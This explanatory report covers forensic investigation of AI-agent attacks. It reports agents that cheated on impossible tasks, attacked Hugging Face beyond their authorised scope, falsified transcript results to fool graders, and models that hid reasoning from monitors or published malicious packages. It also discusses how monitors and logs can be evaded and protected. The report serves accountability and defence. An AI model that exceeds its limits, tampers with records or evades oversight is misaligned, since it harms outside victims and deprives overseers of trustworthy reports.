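The scores do not directly measure power-seeking, since an agent could score highly for overreach by breaking out of a sandbox to cheat on a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack was far larger but fits the same pattern.

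This makes an unfinished task the more likely explanation for an undirected attack, but the 44 incidents can't be used to estimate how much more likely. METR chose them because they appeared deliberate, so they include no malfunctions for comparison. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and that number may reflect Anthropic's openness more than how often its models misbehave. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR also thinks models probably made other, unsuccessful attempts to cheat in its tests, so failed attempts are likely to be underrepresented.

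## Past incidents in which accident and intent were confused

People mistook faults for attacks, and attacks for faults, long before AI agents existed. None of the seven cases below involved a misaligned AI, but investigators eventually explained most of them, so readers can compare what people first believed with the true cause and see what evidence corrected the mistake.

### Two faults that looked like attacks

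On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States failed for nine hours, and about 65 million of the day's 148 million calls did not go through. The company blamed its own software from the start, and a spokeswoman denied that a virus or worm was responsible (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). A day later, a spokesman said AT&T could not "categorically" rule out a hacker, though it remained confident that nobody had sabotaged the network (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

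Sterling's *Crashing The System* recounts that police and telephone security staff went on suspecting hackers. They had some reason to. In June 1989, an anonymous caller had told the telephone company Indiana Bell that he had planted "bombs" in several switching computers, set to go off on a national holiday, and the crash happened on one, Martin Luther King Day. Afterwards, a hacker phoned journalists and claimed that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch during the crash.

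The call and the confession were both weaker evidence than they seemed. The caller described by Stewart had named the 5ESS switch, but the switches that failed were 4ESS models. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) includes a reply from the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who pointed out that the hackers might be lying about their role to gain a reputation. They might also have been inside the switch without causing the failure.

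The true cause was a mistake in a software update that AT&T had installed the month before. When a switch in New York developed a minor problem, it stopped taking calls for a few seconds, reset itself and resumed service. Other switches then changed their records to show that it was available. If a second call from New York reached one of them during that change, the new software garbled some data and the switch shut itself down. When that switch came back, it could cause its neighbours to shut down in the same way.

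Engineers located the faulty software within hours but needed about two weeks to reproduce the failure exactly. Reproducing it provided the best evidence, because it showed that the flaw could bring down the network without a hacker. The network had also recovered once engineers reduced the number of messages between switches, as would be expected if the flaw had caused the failure.

Sources disagree on whether every switch ran the new software. Sterling says that 34 switches running older software were not directly affected, which pointed engineers to the new version, but an AT&T director told the trade magazine *Telephony* that all 114 switches had the new code. A week after the crash, AT&T still did not know what had caused the original problem in New York. That cause mattered less because any switch that reset itself could have started the chain reaction.

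In the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, grounding flights, cancelling surgery and disrupting emergency call centres. NDTV reported that social media users blamed a cyberattack by a global elite or warned of a third world war.

The outage's scale made it look deliberate even to some officials. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) records a hearing at which its chairman, Mark Green, said he would expect a sophisticated state to be behind a catastrophe like this. He also asked whether an AI had decided to release the update that caused it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said no and explained that the company routinely sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day.

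According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules for one type of update allowed for 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates did no harm because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look it up. The update of 19 July required a specific value, so the software tried to read an item that did not exist. Because the software was running in the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer.

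CrowdStrike quickly knew the immediate cause of the outage. Its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) puts the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and the correction at 05:27. Fortune (2024) reported the same day that the chief executive had denied it was a cyberattack. The full explanation came 18 days after the outage.

Records from a crashed computer showed that CrowdStrike's own program had tried to read the invalid memory. The pattern of victims was also consistent with this, since only Windows computers that had a recent version of the program and were online during those 78 minutes were at risk. Mac and Linux computers do not use the file and were unaffected.

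This evidence proved that the update had crashed the computers, but not that the fault was accidental. An intruder inside CrowdStrike could have sent a harmful update to the same customers. A security company might also find a break-in more embarrassing to admit than a bug, so its denial should not settle the question. The history of the fault is more convincing evidence of an accident, because the mismatch had been in the software since February and a gap in the company's tests explained why nobody had noticed it.

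The US cybersecurity agency soon saw criminals using the outage as a pretext for phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or other information. An investigator who found those messages in a victim's logs could easily have linked them to the crash, although they came after it and played no part in causing it.

### An attack that passed for failing equipment

At Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, centrifuges began breaking in unusual numbers in 2009. The New York Times reporter David Sanger later wrote that the Iranians had blamed bad parts, poor engineering or their own incompetence. That was a reasonable first guess because the centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway.

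The cause was Stuxnet, malware that took over the controllers of the centrifuges' motors. It briefly ran the motors too fast, waited about 27 days, then slowed them almost to a stop. During these episodes it showed the operators normal readings. The long waits made the damage look like wear, and the false readings hid the evidence that it wasn't.

The version of Stuxnet that changed the speed of centrifuge motors began spreading in June 2009. A year later, a security company in Belarus found it while examining a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. In November 2010, about 17 months after its release, Symantec, another security company, worked out that it was designed to alter motor speeds. An earlier version, which interfered with the centrifuges' valves, was circulating by 2007 but became known only in 2013.

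Stuxnet's code showed that the damage to centrifuges at Natanz was deliberate. It acted only on controllers connected to particular makes of motor drive running at the high speeds that enrichment requires, and its arrangement of targets matched the plant's groups of 164 centrifuges. A fault would not explain such selectivity. The number of broken centrifuges could not have shown intent, since bad parts might have broken just as many.

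Stuxnet is the worrying precedent for an attack by an AI, because it deceived the people with the best access to the Natanz plant. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying their own transcripts. If they had succeeded, OpenAI's engineers could have been in much the same position as the plant's operators, with detailed records that falsely showed normal activity.

### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq

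In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US Department of Defense computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Investigators named the intrusions Solar Sunrise. Officials suspected Iraq because some of the connections had come through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and the timing did not seem like a coincidence. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

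The intruders were two teenagers in northern California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been advising them. They had used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system that already had a fix. The FBI reached the Californians about three weeks after the first intrusions were detected. Israeli police arrested Tenenbaum in March.

Investigators solved the case by tracing the connections back past the Emirati provider to a small internet company in California, monitoring the traffic there and searching the teenagers' homes. The Emirati traffic had shown only the route some connections took, much as traffic from the Modal customer's machine did in the Hugging Face attack. Officials had linked a real but uninformative clue to a political crisis already on their minds. Nobody had planted evidence against Iraq, whereas the Winter Olympics attack was a deliberate false flag.

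Investigators could easily make the same mistake if an AI attacked during a confrontation with China or Russia. The timing would be weak evidence of who was responsible unless the attack was also connected to the crisis in another way, for example by targeting information that only a party to the crisis would want.

### Deliberate acts with unintended or disputed effects

The worm that spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988 was deliberate, but its worst effects were accidental. As thousands of computers slowed or stopped, their administrators realised that a program was copying itself from machine to machine, and many feared that it was also destroying or stealing data.

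Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had released the worm on purpose but wanted it to spread without attracting attention. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. To stop administrators from protecting their machines by faking a positive result, Morris programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when the result was positive. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check, so copies piled up until the computers could do nothing but run them.

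The New York Times identified Morris within three days. By then, programmers at several universities had analyzed the worm's code and found no instructions to delete files, which showed that it was not designed to cause the destruction people feared. But its methods of breaking into computers and hiding its presence ruled out an innocent experiment on machines he was entitled to use. At Morris's request, a friend had also sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the clogged network delayed it.

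A court convicted Morris in 1990. On appeal, his lawyers argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court disagreed and held that it was enough to prove he intended to enter the computers without permission. An AI agent's developer could, like Morris, cause damage without intending it by launching a program that went much further than expected. But a developer who never intended any unauthorised entry would lack the intent that the appeals court required.

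The cause of the Flash Crash is still disputed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Investigators found no order that matched the first popular explanation, a "fat finger" error in which a trader had supposedly typed "billion" instead of "million".

In an account published almost five months later, the two US market regulators traced the crash to a nervous market and one large sale of contracts that track the value of American shares. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly sold them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their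 combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. On this account, nobody attacked the market, and several programs were doing what their owners had told them to do.

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the same market. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. On the day of the crash, those orders at times made up at least a fifth of the sell orders visible in that market. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

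The guilty plea established that Sarao had tried to deceive other traders, but not how much the deception contributed to the crash. The authorities argued that his orders had helped create the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But Sarao had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, and his program was already off when prices fell most steeply. The economist Eric Aldrich and two colleagues later analysed detailed trading data and found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

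The argument that Sarao was not solely responsible for the Flash Crash seems stronger. A smaller contribution is much harder to rule out, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without his orders. AT&T's engineers could reproduce their network's failure on test equipment, but the Flash Crash depended on thousands of traders responding to each other.

### The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, describes people on social media worrying about cyberattacks and AI. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports that suspected bots of unknown origin produced nearly a third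 of the conspiratorial posts, so the number of such posts was a poor guide even to what the public thought.

The organisations gave separate and mostly mundane causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug and Apple an internal update. *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes the FAA's failure, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, to a router replacement that went wrong.

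The government and the companies have reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own. But AI probably contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, through hurried repairs to flaws that AI tools had found. The tools had recently discovered serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some of the agency's systems had failed to restart after staff installed the fixes.

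Most of these explanations came within hours or days. The evidence for them is weaker than in the CrowdStrike case, because it is largely statements from the organisations concerned, several of which gave the Associated Press no further details. Even so, the different causes make a single attack unlikely, because an attacker would have had to disguise one campaign as a router replacement, a banking bug and several bad updates, and deceive each organisation's engineers.

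People suspected a link mainly because the events happened close together, which is weak evidence. Whittaker, who has covered computer security for more than a decade, says big outages are almost never cyberattacks. After one major failure, people also notice smaller ones they would normally ignore. Microsoft, for instance, had a longer outage in September that received much less attention.

On 24 November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system. It is unclear who did it, and no connection with the outages has been reported. So a statement that the outages were not attacks can be true even though attackers were active around the same time.

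Reassurances about a whole cluster also need careful wording. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as saying he was 98% certain that "this" was not a cyberattack. If each of seven unrelated outages had a 98% chance of not being an attack, the chance that none of them was an attack would be only about 87% (0.98⁷). To be 98% sure about the whole group, an official must be even surer, on average, about each outage.

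### What the comparison supports

| Incident | First suspicion | Cause as now understood | Time taken to learn it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A destructive program | A deliberate release that spread far more than intended | Days | The worm's code |
| AT&T, 1990 | Hackers | A software error | Hours to locate, about two weeks to reproduce | Reproducing the failure |
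| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Three teenagers | About three weeks to reach the first two | Tracing the connections to their source |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Faulty equipment | Sabotage by malware | About 17 months | The malware's code |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A typing error | A large automated sale in a nervous market, with Sarao's part disputed | Almost five months for the official account | Trading records, which did not settle the dispute |
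| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A cyberattack | A faulty update | Just over an hour to correct, 18 days to explain in full | Crash records and the history of the fault |
| US outages, November 2026 | Cyberattacks or AI | Several apparently unrelated faults | Hours or days | The organisations' own statements |

The first suspicion was wrong in five of the seven cases. It was partly right about the Morris worm, which was hostile in that it broke into computers, and no evidence has emerged to support it in the November 2026 outages. But these suspicions often came from outsiders. AT&T and CrowdStrike each gave the correct general explanation in public on the day of the failure, and nothing has yet contradicted what the organisations affected in November said. There is no comparable first statement in the other four cases, because either the victim kept quiet at first or no single organisation ran the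 system.

A quick explanation of a failure from a system's operators therefore deserves some trust, provided their records are sound. Natanz is the exception because Stuxnet had corrupted the readings the plant's operators relied on. Investigators needed evidence the attacker could not change, and they found it in the malware itself.

Code was also decisive for the Morris worm and central to the AT&T and CrowdStrike investigations. Programmers could read each program and work out what it would do in given conditions. They cannot read an AI model's weights in that way, so an investigator who obtains the model that carried out an attack does not have the equivalent of Stuxnet's code. The investigator could still try to reproduce the behaviour, as AT&T's engineers did, although a model may respond differently each time.

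First suspicions were wrong in five of the seven cases, but this sample can't show how often they are wrong in general. The cases are well known largely because people were confused about them, and the many outages that engineers diagnosed correctly at once are missing. The error rate would be 10% if the five mistakes came from 50 major incidents, and 0.1% if they came from 5,000. Nobody has a reliable count of major incidents, which is one reason starting probabilities need separate treatment.

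Mistakes that nobody corrected are also missing, and most of them are probably attacks mistaken for faults. People who mistake a fault for an attack usually keep looking for the attacker and may discover the error, while people who mistake an attack for a fault replace the broken part and stop investigating. Stuxnet came to light only because it had spread to other computers, and an AI's failed attack that an administrator recorded as a glitch might never be re-examined.

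## What the AI's own records and stated reasoning can prove

After an attack by an AI agent, the developer may have a transcript that includes the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, whereas investigators rarely learn what a human attacker was thinking at the time. The transcript can help answer all three questions about an attack, but the agent wrote part of it and may have been able to change other parts.

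### Instructions and orders

Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started with an ExploitGym task. The agents were told in their prompts to use only one specified weakness in the target program and were warned that any other approach would fail.

Later orders came from other agents. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 said that one reason was an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour. Someone who read only one of those transcripts might see an agent obeying an order to attack Hugging Face and suspect that a person had sent it. To test how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the source of each. They traced 93 to an exact action and six more to a likely source. Agents therefore wrote nearly all of the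 messages, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a few human ones among some 63,000.

### What the agents wrote about the attack

Two of the investigators, Wijk and Cotra, work at METR, and the third, Greenblatt, works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used these to estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack.

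Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. This is good evidence against an honest misunderstanding, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts.

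A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Reasoning is more credible when it changes what the agent does next. No agent reported the attack to a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which one considered raising the alarm.

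At least 20% of the agents wrote about tampering with their own transcripts, and earlier, looser counts gave about 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer they thought would read the transcripts, rather than to fool people. Even the clearest signs of deception aimed at people were weak, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious code.

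Hiding from a scorer is cheating on a test, but an agent that hides from its developers may be protecting a longer-term plan. This finding also depends heavily on the agents' candour, because an agent hiding from people would have good reason not to write that down. Some evidence suggests the agents were candid. One wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts, and a search for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

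### Whether stated reasoning can be believed

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. One way to test this is to ask a question twice, the second time with a planted hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me*, a March 2026 paper, applied this test to 12 models using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) defines the result as follows:

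faithfulness rate = hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all hint-influenced answers

If a hint changed 40 answers and the model's reasoning included an acknowledgment of it in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate would be 25%, even if the model never wrote anything false.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often failed to mention what was driving their answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds unfaithful reasoning even in the most advanced public models, though internal tests of more powerful models show improvement.

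Habits learned in training could influence an agent in the same unacknowledged way. An agent in July might have written that it was helping its peers when it was doing so mainly because training had rewarded collaboration. Training records offer a partial check. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the attack. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. These findings support training as a cause, but the review relied partly on stated reasoning, so some of the increase could reflect models describing their cheating more openly.

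Behaviour can also corroborate a stated motive. Many agents wrote that they were cheating because their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. If difficulty had nothing to do with joining the board, that share should have been close to 22%.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that reasoning does not have to be faithful to be useful. For most purposes, it argues, what matters is monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to spot misbehaviour. An agent that writes down its plan to use a stolen password reveals the misbehaviour even if it misdescribes why it wants access. The argument is sound for catching an attack in progress, but an investigator who wants to know why the attack happened still needs faithful reasoning.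 *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) is therefore right to treat the two as separate claims.

Complicated attacks should be harder for a model to hide in its written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word it writes, so it has to work through a hard problem in text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models and found that their reasoning generally still showed when they were following a planted cue, if following it required written steps. The agents in July would probably have struggled to plan a multi-day attack without writing about it. But trying a leaked password takes almost no thought, so an attack that fails at that point may leave no sign in the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues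 that monitoring can fail even when a model needs to write its reasoning down.

Newer models may also be better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI had previously described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling a model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

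Much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so these results show more about what Astra can hide than about what it usually hides. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall.

If AI models become less candid in their reasoning, the absence of an admission loses more of its value as evidence than an admission does. Suppose an agent that knowingly breaks its limits admits this in its reasoning 60% of the time, and an agent that has misunderstood its task writes something similar 2% of the time. An admission would be 30 times as likely from the first agent as from the second. A transcript with no admission would be about 2.5 times as likely from the second as from the first (98% against 40%). If a newer model admitted knowingly breaking its limits only 10% of the time, an admission would still favour deliberate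 rule-breaking by five to one, but its absence would be almost useless as evidence (98% against 90%).

So investigators should usually give more weight to an admission than to a clean transcript. They should be especially careful with statements that excuse the agent, as Anthropic found when it revised its explanation of its capture-the-flag incidents.

### Altered and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7%, contained one or more results that the agent had made up in place of what the computer returned. The 7% is a share of the transcripts, not of their contents. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, and every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

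The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the investigators' first search for deception missed all the falsifications, and a later search missed those by the agent that had founded the message board. A subtle forgery would be harder to find, but the investigators think that if any agent had managed one, they would probably have seen attempts of intermediate quality too. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries by 13 July, when the period they studied ended.

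OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Yet OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which the investigators found false results. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI does not say whether they do. Whether agents can alter the record that monitors see matters because OpenAI now relies on monitors that examine agents' actions as well as their reasoning.

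Gaps in records can be harder to notice than forgeries. The container resets that left gaps in the transcripts also erased the agents' recent memories. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending, which survived on the board but not in the transcript. Even if the agent was honest, its later reasoning could not have explained them.

A developer can also create a gap by choosing which transcripts to share. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified results until their third visit, when they received a much fuller set. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

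### When an AI reads the evidence

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model nearly all the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol made ordinary mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy was asked to review the case and suggested that the first might have made the case sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

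The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A lie would be harder to catch in a negative finding, such as that 1,300 transcripts contain no serious attempt to deceive people, than in a quoted admission, which a person can check in a few minutes. Investigators could test a negative finding by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. They could also repeat the search with another developer's model, which would have less in common with the AI under investigation.

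### What makes a record trustworthy

Developers can protect their records in several ways, but each leaves something unprotected.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that the agent cannot reach | An agent deleting or editing old entries | The entry was false when the system recorded it |
| Tamper-evident storage | Anyone changing stored entries unnoticed | The entry was false, or the system never recorded it |
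| Independent timestamps | Mistakes about the order of events | The time is right but the description is wrong |
| Comparison with a victim's or provider's logs | False claims about what happened on other systems | The other party did not log the event |

Tamper-evident storage usually gives each log entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the developer needs to send the latest one regularly to someone outside, such as an auditor. The auditor does not need to see the log and can later check whether its fingerprints still match the ones the developer sent.

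These measures would not have prevented the falsifications in July, because the results were already false when they entered the transcripts. To catch this kind of falsification, a developer needs to record the same action at a second point outside the agent's control, such as the gateway that carries its network traffic, and compare the two records.

Such comparisons depend on accurate times. The transcripts from July had only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct when each action took place. They checked their method against the exact times of 20 actions. One falsification still appeared to have happened before the message board existed, and they suspect a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a false alarm. An error like that could easily lead an investigator to conclude that an agent had invented a technique it had copied from another.

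A victim's logs are particularly useful because the developer does not control them. Hugging Face says it cut the attackers off on 13 July, and transcripts from OpenAI show agents finding around then that their stolen keys no longer worked. CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks, but it was working for OpenAI, so its support is less independent than the victim's own records.

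After one of the agents accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures. But at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Developers' tamper-evident logs are likewise useful only if somebody checks them.

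### If an AI does not write its reasoning down

Future models may do more of their reasoning without producing any text. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, allowing more calculation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

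Investigators would still have the agent's instructions, its actions and any messages it exchanged with other agents. In the Hugging Face case, these records would have been enough to show which company's models had acted and that their prompts had set a different task. The messages about fooling the scorer and the agents' searches for test material would together have been strong evidence of cheating.

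Without the written reasoning, however, investigators would have found it much harder to tell whether the agents knew the attack was forbidden. Their prompts limited them to one weakness in one program, but an agent can misapply a rule it has been given. Investigators would also have had less evidence about whom the agents meant to deceive, since a transcript falsified to fool a scorer can look just like one falsified to fool an engineer.

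The loss would matter most if defenders blocked a lone agent early. The agent would have sent no messages to other agents, and its few recorded actions might fit almost any aim, so a sentence of its reasoning might be the only direct evidence of what it was trying to do.

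## Re-running, questioning and inspecting the suspect model

When an attack leaves too little evidence, investigators can get more from the AI itself, using methods that wouldn't work on a human suspect. They can repeatedly run the model from the point just before the attack to see what it does. They can also change one detail and run it again, stop it partway to ask questions, or examine its internal calculations.

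### Restoring the moment before the attack

During a run, a language model works from its weights, which stay the same, and the text it is given. An investigator who has the weights can therefore give the model the transcript up to a particular action and have it generate the next action again. The result may differ each time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier research that describes this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Repeated re-runs can show how often a model in that position would take the same action, but they can't confirm what happened in the original run.

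To re-run the suspect model, investigators need the exact version of it, its instructions and its tools. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, says that developers must at least keep the message history and copies of the files the model was using. Nobody can keep a copy of every website an agent visited, so the essay suggests having another language model write the replies those sites might have sent.

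Re-running an incident from the beginning is slow. The runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 50 full repeats would take 500 to 1,700 hours. Investigators therefore usually restart just before the important action. But the transcript then already contains every earlier bad decision, so the result shows only how often the model would continue once it had got that far.

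Re-running could be especially useful after a failed attack, because investigators can let the attack succeed in a replica. If a filter stopped an agent's SQL injection, investigators could write a fake reply showing that the injection worked, then see whether the agent took one school statistic and stopped or started collecting passwords. OpenAI could try this if it still has the transcript behind the Department of Education probe.

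### How many repeats are enough

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance that it never does so in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with 50 clean runs at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that behaves well 50 times in a row could still misbehave in nearly 6% of runs. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit, which is about 0.6% for 500 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. Even 0.3% may be too high for a company that runs many agents, since at that rate 10,000 agents would produce about 30 incidents.

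Re-runs in which the attack does not recur therefore rarely clear a model. A repeat of the attack is more informative, because it shows that the model and its situation were enough to produce the behaviour without an outside hacker. AT&T's engineers showed the same about their faulty software by reproducing its failure.

Investigators learn more about the cause by changing one feature and comparing the rates. With 50 runs of each version, a 10-percentage-point difference could easily be chance, but a difference of more than 20 points probably isn't.

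One cause of a model's behaviour can also hide the effect of another. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked Kimi K2.5, an openly published Chinese model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35%, and it reached about 3% only when they removed several concerns at once. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other concerns were gone. An investigator who changes one feature and sees no effect therefore can't rule that feature out as a cause, because another may have been enough to produce the behaviour.

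### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the break-ins by three Claude models during capture-the-flag exercises mainly to operational failures, partly because the models had described their targets as simulated. It also reported, as an encouraging sign, that the newest model had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

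By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic kept both causes but called them biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the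 scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its reasoning described the internet as simulated.

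To test whether that was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real. But the original model did consider the question, since in its reasoning it attributed 72% of the results to the simulation.

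The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from re-running the model from just before it committed to uploading the package. When researchers added clues that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

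When told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. It therefore seems to have been willing to risk harming outsiders as long as it had some doubt that the system was live, which is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness.

Anthropic's experiments on the three models gave different results.

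| Model | Change | What researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet is real | Actions outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the action | Runs that stop | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Runs that stop | 0% | 40% |
| Research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Runs that back off within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
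| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | Actions against the target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access is not permitted | Actions against the target | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Actions against the target | 69% | 0% |

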